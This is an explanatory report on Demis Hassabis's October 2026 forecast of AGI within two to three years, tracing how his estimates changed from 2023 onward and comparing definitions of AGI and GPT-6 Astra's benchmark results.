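# Demis Hassabis's October 2026 forecast of AGI within two to three years

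## Who Hassabis is and what he said in the profile

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded the laboratory now called Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for work he did there. In October 2026 he told The Wall Street Journal's magazine that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive within two to three years. Researchers have no agreed definition of AGI, but the term roughly means an AI system that can do everything a human mind can do, as opposed to one that excels at chess or at writing code. Hassabis uses a demanding definition that requires all the cognitive abilities of the human mind.

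Hassabis spoke only briefly about the date, saying "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, and Hunt (2026), in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, both quote these sentences but give the two-to-three-year figure in their own words. (A "timeline" here is an estimate of when AGI will arrive.) Earlier in the year, he had estimated three to five years. Counted from the profile's publication, around 21 October 2026, the new range runs from October 2028 to October 2029. These dates are approximate because none of the reports dates the interview, and Kanchwala's wording, "within" two to three years, also allows for an arrival before October 2028.

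The press reports disagree on how firmly Hassabis made the forecast. The Ukrainian outlet InternetUA reports that AGI "may" appear in two to three years (*«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ*, 2026). Kanchwala writes that Hassabis "expects" it. The strongest version is 程's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026), in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, which opens with a line in quotation marks to the effect that AGI will fully arrive within two to three years. No other report has that sentence, and it goes well beyond the words the others quote, so it is probably the writer's own summary, and the weaker reading is safer.

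Ben Cohen interviewed Hassabis for the profile because he was one of seven honourees of the magazine's 2026 Innovator Awards, with a ceremony in New York on 29 October. The magazine has given the awards since 2011 to people in fields from technology to fashion and cooking. Most of what the press has quoted from the interview is about subjects other than AGI timelines, such as his habit of working in the middle of the night, his hopes for physics and medicine, and what he would count as winning. Interviewers writing a prize profile rarely ask how uncertain a prediction is, and it would be unfair to read his two short remarks as a worked-out forecast.

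### From chess to AlphaFold

Hassabis was a chess prodigy, then a video game developer in the 1990s, then a neuroscientist. His doctoral research dealt with patients who had damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that memory depends on. He showed that they had lost the ability to imagine new scenes as well as to recall old ones. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind. In a conversation at Stanford's business school, which McDowell (2026) published in June, he recalled the business plan he took to investors. Step one was to solve intelligence, by which he meant building AGI, and step two was to use it to solve everything else. He said the investors "were quite confused".

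DeepMind started with games because they have clear goals and a program can play them any number of times. Its first system had to learn the Atari game Pong from only the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen. For months the system could not win a single point, and the company's couple of million dollars of funding was running out. Hassabis wondered whether he was ten or twenty years too early. Then the system won a point, and soon it was winning whole games. It combined deep learning, which finds patterns in raw data, with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and keeps to those that earn a reward. The same combination led to AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

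DeepMind then built AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, a problem biologists had worked on for half a century. Laboratories had by then determined about 150,000 structures by experiment, out of some 200 million known proteins. DeepMind ran AlphaFold on all 200 million proteins and put the results online for free; Hassabis says three million researchers now use it. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and in 2024 Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared in the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, as Fortune's *Google DeepMind leaders Hassabis and Jumper win Nobel Prize for chemistry* (2024) reported. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. He founded it in 2021, according to Computer Weekly.

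This record counts somewhat in favour of his date. He told the Stanford audience that most people thought protein folding was at least ten or twenty years off when his team took it on, and they were wrong. But that is his own account of a success, and building things is a different skill from predicting when they will be built. AlphaFold also had a well-defined target and a public database to learn from, while a system meant to match the whole human mind has neither in the same sense.

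### The change of role in August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as senior vice president and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu now oversees the laboratory's frontier research and the development of Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models. Pichai and Hassabis explained the change in staff memos made public the same day in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the big picture. Pichai wrote that the two had long been discussing a role of this kind.

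Several reports of the October profile missed the change. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), still calls him chief executive, and InternetUA's headline calls him the head of Google DeepMind. (程 gives the new titles correctly, and they match those on Google's *Featured authors* page.) The error misleads readers about where the forecast comes from. Kavukcuoglu has been in charge of building Google's models since August, and by some accounts he had been for a good while before that. The Information, a technology news site, wrote that he already ran the laboratory day to day, with Hassabis as its public face and visionary scientist. Hassabis came close to agreeing in his own memo, where he wrote that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues, "as they have been for a while".

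The handover came during a bad summer for Google's frontier models, the term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In mid-2026 the leading ones came from two rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google had presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May and promised it for June, but it missed that date and another in mid-July, and was still testing the model in early August. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, spoke to three DeepMind engineers who blamed the delays on the company's failure to prioritize coding ability. The head of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, told her that Google's strongest released model now trailed those of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories.

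People were also leaving the laboratory. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI, and Jumper, the other DeepMind Nobel laureate, went to Anthropic. On the day of Hassabis's announcement, Jeff Dean, the laboratory's chief scientist and a Google employee for 27 years, said he was leaving to start a company with three other researchers. Alphabet's shares fell around 5%, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026).

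Accounts differ on whether all this pushed Hassabis out of the chief executive's job. Some DeepMind staff wondered whether the chairmanship was the first step towards his departure, and one engineer told Nolan that reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson called the new role an expanded one. The company did not link the change to delayed models and said Dean's departure was a separate matter, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

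### What the reports leave out

No report of the profile gives a probability, so "two to three years" could stand for quite different beliefs. It might be Hassabis's median forecast, the date by which he thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. It might also be the range he finds most likely, or the earliest he thinks plausible. Someone who sees a 60% chance of AGI by October 2029 and someone who sees a 15% chance could both truthfully say that it "could" come within three years, but a government would prepare very differently for a 60% chance than for a 15% chance.

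No report names a technical result that changed his mind. Hunt says the specific progress behind the shorter estimate is an open question. Two other reports give reasons, but neither reason can be traced to anything he said in the profile.

The first is progress in AI agents, which 

*Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026), an article on a French news site, gives progress in AI agents as a reason for the forecast. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which waits for an instruction and answers it, an AI agent carries out a task over many steps, making choices along the way and using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The article takes this reason from an interview five months earlier, which appeared in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). "We can see agents really happening now," Hassabis said there, and he asked his listeners to imagine what they would be like in another year.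 He also said that coding agents were already making engineers much more productive, which he called "soft self-improvement". He gave this reason for an older forecast, when he still expected AGI around 2030 and saw 2029 as a possibility. It may well apply to the new forecast too, but nobody quotes him saying so.

澎湃新闻 instead cites results from Isomorphic Labs as one of the grounds for the new estimate. This looks like the reporter's inference, since no quotation from Hassabis supports it. The article goes on to mention a $2.1 billion funding round in May 2026 and a February technical report on the company's drug design software. Both came before the June conversation at Stanford, where, according to the same article, Hassabis was still saying three to five years, so they can hardly explain why he later shortened his estimate. The funding round also reflects what investors think of a drug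 company, which is little evidence of how close anyone is to general intelligence.

### His access and his interests

Hassabis knows things that outside forecasters do not. Under the August arrangement he still advises the laboratory's leaders "across models and research", in Pichai's words, and his memo praised the progress of Gemini 4, which Google had not released. He can see what is in training and which research ideas are starting to work, while outsiders have to judge from finished products. If something important changed between June and October, he was in a position to notice.

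His inside view is limited to one company, which was behind in August. He told Axios in May that he talks to the heads of the other leading laboratories about safety measures. They probably do not show him their unreleased models, though. It is also unclear how closely he followed the daily work on Gemini. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan they had never seen him walk around the Gemini area of the office. Google responded that he was often in the London office, where he is based, and regularly visited the California office.

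Hassabis also has a stake in how people see Alphabet's AI, because he is the parent company's chief scientist and leads a drug company that has raised billions of dollars on the promise of the technology. After a summer of missed dates and departures, Alphabet had good reason to want investors and researchers to believe that its laboratory was close to a major advance. In May, Hassabis said that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity", a supposed point at which AI transforms the world beyond recognition. He then told Axios that he had chosen such terms partly because they were "a little bit provocative", to get governments and economists to prepare. He was explaining his choice of words, and nothing suggests that he adjusted his forecast for the same purpose, but wanting more urgency gives him a reason to predict an early date.

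Self-interest does not explain the change very well, though. In December 2025 Hassabis was still saying that AGI might be five to ten years away, according to 24matins, and Alphabet would have profited from a shorter forecast then too. Google's position had changed by October 2026. Its Gemini 3 had outperformed every rival in late 2025, but by the following summer Google was trying to catch up. It had fallen behind because OpenAI and Anthropic had released models that, in Axios's judgement, significantly advanced the state of the art. Those releases would be a reason for anyone to shorten their timeline, although a cynic could say that Hassabis began to promise more once his company had less to show.

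## How his estimate changed between 2023 and October 2026

Hassabis's dated statements show his estimate falling steadily only from about May 2026, although most reports of the October profile describe a step-by-step drop from five to ten years, to three to five, and now to two to three. He had already said "three to five years" in January 2025, a period that includes his entire October 2026 range. Two months later he was saying five to ten years, and a report from January 2026 still gives that figure. When he named a particular year, it was usually 2030.

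### From "a few years" to five to ten

On 2 May 2023 Hassabis told a conference hosted by The Wall Street Journal that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away". Bove (2023) quotes the full sentence in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*, but the headline includes only the first half. The second half extends the estimate to 2033. Without it, Hassabis would seem to have made a bold forecast that was close to failing by 2026.

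The "three to five years" estimate of early 2025 comes from *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (Kantrowitz, 2025), an interview at the company's London offices published on 23 January. Hassabis first said that AGI was "still probably a handful of years away" and listed abilities that models then lacked. Kantrowitz asked whether that meant a couple of years, and Hassabis replied, "I think we're probably three to five years away." The remark sounded cautious at the time because he was correcting a shorter guess.

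In March, also in London, Hassabis gave a longer estimate, saying that AGI would emerge in the next five or ten years and that there was "quite a lot of research work to go" (Browne, 2025, *AI that can match humans at any task will be here*). Taken literally, the two estimates do not overlap, because the January range ends in January 2030 and the March range begins in March 2030. Hassabis mentioned no setback in between, and it is hard to think of one that would have added years to the wait in eight weeks.

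He kept to five to ten years for the rest of 2025. In an interview that Wired (2025) released on 3 June, he put the chance of AGI in that period at perhaps 50%. Soon afterwards, Burleigh (2025) reported in *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years* that DeepMind was "dead on track" to possibly create AGI in five to ten years. The article did not mention the 50% chance, and its headline gave only the lower end of the range. At a summit in San Francisco on 4 December, Hassabis called AGI "quite close" and then said "I think we're like 5 to 10 years away" (quoted in Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks*, 2025).

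### 2030 as the central date

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, where he appeared with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Hassabis gave a 50% chance of AGI "within the decade", in Fortune's (2026) wording. That could mean by 2030 or within ten years. A transcript from Gee (2026) supports the first reading, because the moderator recalled that a year earlier Hassabis had given a 50% chance by the end of the decade. If the moderator remembered correctly, Hassabis's odds for 2030 were the same in January 2026 as in January 2025, when he told Kantrowitz that AGI was three to five years away.

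Kantrowitz interviewed him again at Davos, in a podcast that Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026) dates to 23 January. Heise's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports from a Big Technology interview, apparently this one, that he expected AGI in five to ten years "at the earliest". This is hard to reconcile with what he said on the panel, because the range would begin in January 2031, just after the date by which he gave AGI an even chance of arriving.

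Kanchwala says some outlets reported that Hassabis gave a window longer than three to five years at the India AI Impact Summit in February, but does not give the figure. In an interview that 20VC's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026) published on 7 April, he saw "a very good chance of it being within the next five years", according to the transcript *Demis Hassabis*. The interviewer asked whether that was closer than he used to think. "Not really," he said. He said that when DeepMind started in 2010, his co-founder Shane Legg had written blog posts that extrapolated the growth of computing power and the improvement of algorithms. The posts put AGI about twenty years away, which again gives 2030, and Hassabis thought they were "pretty much on track". He also spoke to the start-up investor Y Combinator that month, but 24matins reports only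 a list of unsolved problems from that conversation, and no date.

In May, at Stanford in the same week as Google's I/O developer conference, he named the year himself, saying AGI was only a few years away, "maybe like 20, 30 plus or minus a year". The wording comes from an automated transcript McDowell published, and Hassabis plainly meant the year 2030. After his I/O appearance, he told Axios that he still broadly expected AGI in 2030 but now thought 2029 was possible.

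The statements from the summer are vaguer. In a July essay, Hassabis wrote that AGI was "only a few short years away", and in his August memo to staff he wrote that it felt "close at hand". Also in August, the newsletter The AI Corner published a more specific estimate from his on-stage interview with the computer scientist Wendy Hall. He said "Around four or five years... so around 2030", and the newsletter adds that he gave this 50% odds. The write-up doesn't date the interview, so he may have said this well before he changed jobs.

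The table lists the estimates in order. Wording not in quotation marks is a reporter's paraphrase. The midpoint is the middle of the implied range, and Hassabis never gave one.

| Date | Occasion | What he said | Implied dates | Midpoint | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2023 | Wall Street Journal conference | "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | By May 2033 | – | Bove |
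| 23 January 2025 (published) | Big Technology interview | "probably three to five years away" | January 2028 to January 2030 | January 2029 | Kantrowitz |
| March 2025 | Remarks in London | Five or ten years | March 2030 to March 2035 | September 2032 | Browne |
| 3 June 2025 (released) | Wired interview | Perhaps a 50% chance in five to ten years | June 2030 to June 2035 | December 2032 | Wired |
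| 4 December 2025 | Axios summit | "like 5 to 10 years away" | December 2030 to December 2035 | June 2033 | Axios |
| January 2026 | Davos panel | 50% chance within the decade | Even odds by 2030 | – | Fortune |
| January 2026 | Big Technology podcast, Davos | Five to ten years at the earliest | January 2031 to January 2036 | July 2033 | Heise |
| February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit | A window longer than three to five years | – | – | Kanchwala |
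| 7 April 2026 (published) | 20VC interview | "a very good chance" within five years | By April 2031 | – | 20VC |
| May 2026 | Stanford talk | 2030 "plus or minus a year" | 2029 to 2031 | 2030 | McDowell |
| May 2026 | Axios interview | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 or 2030 | – | Axios |
| July 2026 | Essay | "only a few short years away" | – | – | Hassabis |
| August 2026 (written up) | Interview with Wendy Hall | "around 2030" | Around 2030 | – | The AI Corner |
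| 5 August 2026 | Staff memo | "close at hand" | – | – | Hassabis |
| October 2026 | Wall Street Journal Magazine profile | Two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 | April 2029 | Kanchwala |

### How far the date moved

The size of the change depends heavily on the starting point. It is large when measured from December 2025, when his estimate was five to ten years, with a midpoint of June 2033. His October 2026 estimate of two to three years has a midpoint of April 2029. The midpoint therefore moved four years and two months earlier in less than eleven months.

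Hassabis's October 2026 estimate is almost the same as the one he gave Kantrowitz in January 2025. The midpoint of the January range was January 2029, three months earlier than the October midpoint, and the October range falls entirely within the January one. On these figures, Hassabis lengthened his estimate by more than three and a half years in the spring of 2025 and had returned to roughly his January estimate by the autumn of 2026.

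May 2026 is probably the fairest starting point, because at Stanford that month Hassabis named a year, 2030, and a margin of error. The middle of 2030 is about fifteen months later than April 2029, the midpoint of his October forecast. His estimate therefore moved earlier by about fifteen months in five months, which is fast, but much slower than the comparison with December suggests.

In May 2026 Hassabis said AGI was three to five years away, and in October he said two to three. The midpoint of his range fell from four years to two and a half, a drop of eighteen months. Five of those months had passed between the two forecasts. If he meant both ranges in the same way, the other thirteen reflect a change of opinion.

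In 2025, by contrast, Hassabis repeated the same estimate, "five to ten years", in March, June and December, which moved the midpoint nine months later over that period. He surely did not mean to announce a delay. "Five to ten years" is a round phrase that a busy person can repeat for a year without recalculating. This is a good reason to distrust the four-year figure, because its baseline is the least carefully updated estimate in the table.

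### Why the ranges are hard to compare

Hassabis told 20VC that he has "a probability distribution around the timings", meaning that he considers many years possible, some more likely than others. He has never published that distribution. Apart from a few mentions of 50%, he has only briefly described parts of it in answer to different questions.

This may be enough to explain the odd jump in early 2025. Suppose he gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2030 and 75% by the end of 2035. Only the 50% figure has any basis in what he reportedly said; the other two are invented for the example. He could then tell one interviewer three to five years, thinking of 2028 to 2030, and another five to ten years, thinking of 2030 to 2035, without having changed his view.

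Hassabis also worded his estimates differently. He said in 2023 that AGI "could" be a few years away, and in January 2025 that it was "probably" three to five years away, which sounds like a claim about the most likely outcome. If his October 2026 forecast meant only that AGI could arrive within two to three years, it was less firm than the one from January 2025.

Even the 50% figures are hard to compare. At Davos in January 2026, he gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, which makes that his median forecast. In the June 2025 Wired interview, he gave a 50% chance of AGI in five to ten years. That might mean an even chance by 2035, or an even chance between 2030 and 2035 with some further chance of it arriving sooner. Depending on the reading, his median in June 2025 was either the same as in January 2026 or up to five years later.

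The October range has a different problem: it is only one year wide. In May, Hassabis allowed a year on either side of 2030, and the previous December his range spanned five years. Nobody can know when an unprecedented technology will arrive to within a year, and his remarks at Stanford about "huge uncertainty" suggest he would agree. "Two to three years" is better read as "quite soon" than as a claim that 2028 is too early and 2030 too late.

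None of this explains the change away entirely. In April, when asked directly whether his timeline had moved, Hassabis said not really. In October, he volunteered that he was "updating nearer and nearer". These statements are the best evidence that he shortened his estimate during 2026, because they describe the direction of his thinking and don't depend on how a range is converted into dates.

### Where the reports disagree

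Kanchwala notes that outlets give different figures for Hassabis's earlier estimates and calls the exact trajectory disputed. Much of the disagreement arises because reporters start from different interviews.

24matins correctly reports his estimates from December 2025, May 2026 and October 2026, but it starts with the longest estimate in the table, so its sequence shows an unbroken decline. 程 writes that Hassabis long held firmly to an estimate of at least five to ten years, then shortened it to three to five at the start of 2026. The interview with Kantrowitz contradicts the first claim, and Heise's report from Davos casts doubt on the second.

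The source of the "three to five years" estimate from early 2026 is unclear. Kanchwala attributes it to the profile, but the phrase doesn't appear in any of the dated interviews from that year. The profile may have rounded his Stanford answer from May 2026, when he gave 2030 plus or minus a year, which was about three to five years away. If so, "earlier in 2026" would mean May, and his estimate would have fallen to two to three years within months rather than over most of the year.

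澎湃新闻 garbles the Stanford answer. It quotes him as saying three to five years with an error of no more than one year, which gives the estimate two different margins. The phrase "20, 30" in the automated transcript may have caused the confusion. The article also places the conversation in June, two months after his April interview. Stanford published it on 18 June, but it took place in May, since the university's president, Jonathan Levin, said on stage that Hassabis had spoken at the Google event "earlier this week".

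The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*, a July write-up of an interview with the news outlet Semafor, offers even less support for its figure. An estimate of two to five years would fill the gap between his May and October estimates, but none of the quotations in the article contains it. The closest is a remark that biological and nuclear risks may come "in the next couple of years", which is a forecast about dangers from AI, not about when AGI will arrive.

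The March 2025 remarks show how reporters can change the meaning of a forecast while keeping its numbers. Browne reports that AGI would emerge in five or ten years. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade* reports that only the "first forms" of AGI would emerge in that time, which is a lower bar. A month later, Nolan (2025), in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, writes that AGI would "likely" arrive in that period and notes that 2030 was at the early end of Hassabis's range. The year 2030 was therefore both the start of his estimate and the headline date for a paper by his laboratory, whose researchers had called it merely plausible.

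### The reasons he gave

Hassabis has explained why AGI is near, or why it has not arrived yet, more often than he has explained a change in his estimate. In 2023 he pointed to the pace of recent progress, which he thought might accelerate. Throughout 2025 he stressed what was missing. He told the Axios summit that December that scaling up existing models would probably not be enough, and that one or two advances on the level of AlphaGo or the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, would still be needed.

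He was still cautious at Davos. According to Stellar Moments, he argued that coding and mathematics are easier to automate than other work because a system's answers can be checked. Fast progress in those two fields may not carry over to fields where checking is slow or difficult. The newsletter Sources, which also interviewed him that week, described him as more conservative about the rate of progress than some of his peers.

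By April his doubts about the technical route seemed to have eased a little. He told 20VC that there "might be a 50/50 chance" that a breakthrough was still needed, whereas in December he had suspected that one or two were. Less need for a breakthrough would be a good reason to shorten a forecast, since nobody can plan when one will happen. But he denied in the same interview that he had changed his timeline, and in The AI Corner's account of the talk with Hall he still expects one or two breakthroughs, so he may have been speaking loosely in April.

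The clearest explanations date from May. Axios wrote that his estimate of four years or less reflected growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. At Stanford he said that AI agents and their use of tools had become "genuinely useful" that year, and that "several things that I thought were maybe a bit further out" were now coming together. He did not say what those things were, but he was acknowledging that some developments had come sooner than he expected. Only weeks earlier, he had said that his view had not really changed.

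Hassabis acknowledged to Axios that he wanted to create urgency. He expressed similar urgency at Stanford, saying that "we don't have long to prepare" and that economists were too sceptical. He could create urgency by emphasizing the earlier dates he thought possible, without saying anything he believed to be false. In the Stanford talk, however, he also complained that some of his peers were "way too certain", and suggested that some of the industry's messaging might be motivated by raising money.

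## What Hassabis means by AGI

For Hassabis, an AGI must have every cognitive ability of the human mind. Some of his rivals require less, so his date is hard to compare with theirs. In InternetUA's account of the October profile, he stresses the word "general", meaning a wide range of intellectual abilities rather than separate skills. He also expects an AGI to think consistently and offer original ideas, and he believes current models fall short on both.

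Hassabis had already set out these requirements in January 2025, when he told Kantrowitz that an AGI should show "pretty consistent, robust behavior across the board", whereas the models of the time were very strong at some things and "surprisingly weak" at others. He also wanted a system that could come up with its own scientific hypotheses as well as prove existing ones. He pointed out that AI could already play Go like a world champion, but asked whether it could have invented the game.

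The demand for invention is a little at odds with Hassabis's other requirements. Most adults have the full range of human abilities and use them fairly reliably, but hardly anyone invents a game as good as Go or a new theory of physics. For creativity, Hassabis seems to have in mind the best human minds rather than typical ones. His proposed Einstein Test, in which a system would have to rediscover Einstein's physics from earlier knowledge, also suggests this. Anyone who takes "human-level" to mean the level of an ordinary person should expect AI to reach that level before it meets Hassabis's definition of AGI.

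### Why the human mind, and why test scores are not enough

The reports of the profile do not give Hassabis's reason for using the human mind as the standard. 澎湃新闻 does quote Hassabis, a former neuroscientist, as saying that the ultimate goal is to build AI and understand the mind, and then to use AI to understand science.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at his laboratory are more explicit. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), they write that a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have would be a "philosophical milestone" and have countless uses, from personal tuition to scientific tools. They accept that the comparison with humans is imperfect, because some parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines and machines probably have cognitive processes that people lack.

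程 reports that Hassabis regards the industry's pursuit of high scores on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), AIME (school competition mathematics) and SWE-bench (real software repairs) as optimization for narrow tasks. 程 doesn't quote him on this, and Kanchwala mentions only "strong scores on narrow tests", so the three examples may be 程's own.

The argument is sound whoever chose the examples. We can infer a lot about a person from a hard exam because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can answer doctoral-level physics questions can almost certainly also plan a trip and remember yesterday's conversation. That inference fails for AI models. 24matins notes that a model can solve a complex mathematics problem and then make mistakes in elementary logic. Developers can also train a model on material that resembles a public test, which raises its score without making it much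 better at anything else.

### How other researchers define it

The term AGI is older than DeepMind. According to Burnell and colleagues, Mark Gubrud first used it in 1997, for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can work almost anywhere that would otherwise need human intelligence. Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg came up with it independently in 2001.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, which divided AGI into stages and rated systems separately on performance and generality. According to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the researchers placed the language models of the time at the first stage, "Emerging AGI". They reserved "Competent AGI", the stage closest to what most people had meant by AGI, for systems that did not yet exist.

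The laboratory's 2026 framework, by Burnell and colleagues including Legg, is closer to Hassabis's wording. It divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

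To measure a system, researchers would give it a range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent body should audit both the tasks and the results. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would then do the same tasks under the same conditions. For each faculty, the researchers would calculate the share of those people that the system outperforms. The resulting profile might show that a system beats 95% of people at reasoning but only 10% at learning, a gap that an overall average would hide.

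This procedure is well suited to testing the breadth and consistency Hassabis demands, but much less suited to testing invention. Burnell and colleagues decided against making creativity a separate faculty because researchers disagree about how to measure it and judging the quality of novel work is subjective. They cover some of its components elsewhere, such as the ability to switch between ways of thinking. A system could therefore get the top score in all ten faculties without ever having proposed a scientific hypothesis.

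Burnell and colleagues don't set a pass mark either. They think even a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty would need "further scrutiny", because no sample of people captures everything humans can do. When the framework appeared in March 2026, there were also large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest to help fill them.

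Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, do set a pass mark. Their 33 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the field. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they break this down using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. It gives ten abilities:

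- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each of the ten abilities is worth 10%, and AGI means a score of 100%. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

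Hendrycks and colleagues set a lower bar than Hassabis in one respect. They require what an educated individual can typically do, which does not include founding a new branch of physics. Their scoring is also lenient towards uneven ability in systems that fall short of 100%. A system with full marks in nine areas and none in the tenth would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI. But if the tenth area were forming new memories, a person with the same gap would need constant care.

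*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) offers a remedy that fits Hassabis's insistence on consistency. It treats general intelligence as adequacy in every domain and replaces the plain average with a family of averages controlled by an exponent, p. The calculation raises each score to the power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak scores count for more. As p approaches zero, the result approaches the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, so a single zero brings the total to zero. Applied strictly, this method would reduce GPT-5's 57% to 0% because of its missing memory.

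OpenAI defines AGI by the work a system can do. Its charter, quoted in Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026), describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition without having original ideas, and it could lack other human abilities if most paid work did not depend on them. The charter is stricter than the psychological definitions in other ways, because it requires a system to outperform people and to work with little supervision. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish between the two kinds of definition and describe theirs as concerning "human-level AI, not economy-level AI".

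### What Greg Brockman said in September

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it might come to mark the arrival of AGI. He said, "I think it might be about this model", and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to judge for themselves. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him, via The Washington Post, as saying "I think we're there."

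Other remarks from the briefing are vaguer. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces a report from the technology site The New Stack in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and says it is "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era has begun. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said that the term had triggered contract provisions under an earlier agreement with Microsoft but no longer did, and that he now saw it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

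Brockman had been equally vague about which model counted as AGI. Thompson (2026) interviewed him before the launch in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. According to 卜's Chinese summary of the interview, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*, he thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

程 drops all of these qualifications. 程 jokes that AGI had already arrived "last month" at the company next door, and says Brockman announced on 3 September that humanity had entered the AGI era. The wording nearly matches the headline of IT之家's *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (2026), which covers an interview Brockman gave later that month to the venture capital firm a16z. 程 probably attached the later phrase to the earlier event. 程 also reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia,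 answered "now" when a podcast host asked how many years away AGI was. Huang then added that AI agents had no chance of building a company like Nvidia by themselves.

Brockman seems to sincerely believe that something important has changed, but his claim is a personal judgement about a term he calls fuzzy, so it is weak evidence that anyone has built what Hassabis is forecasting. Hassabis evidently did not consider Astra to be AGI, because it had been out for seven weeks when he said in October that AGI was "soon".

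### GPT-6 Astra against the definitions

Astra is a good case for comparing the definitions because its scores are public and its maker has raised the question of AGI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 96% on GPQA. It lists much lower scores on Agents' Last Exam, a computer-use test (59.3%), Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge (57.2%), and AutomationBench, which measures professional work (41.4%).

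The most striking result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. About 500 members of the public played the games for comparison. Astra scored 99.9% in its better setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In a run at its highest effort setting, it needed fewer moves than the typical successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, has its own definition of AGI, which is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

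OpenAI has published no Astra scores on the Hendrycks or DeepMind frameworks, so the verdicts on those are inferences from its other results.

| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better than an educated adult at many cognitive tasks | Yes | Near-perfect scores in mathematics and science |
| OpenAI's charter | Not shown | High scores on selected tasks don't establish "most" paid work |
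| ARC Prize | Not shown | The games are far simpler than the real world |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably not | Requires 100%, including long-term memory storage |
| Burnell and colleagues | Undecidable | No published profile and no pass mark |
| Hassabis | No | Uneven results, and he still puts AGI two to three years away |

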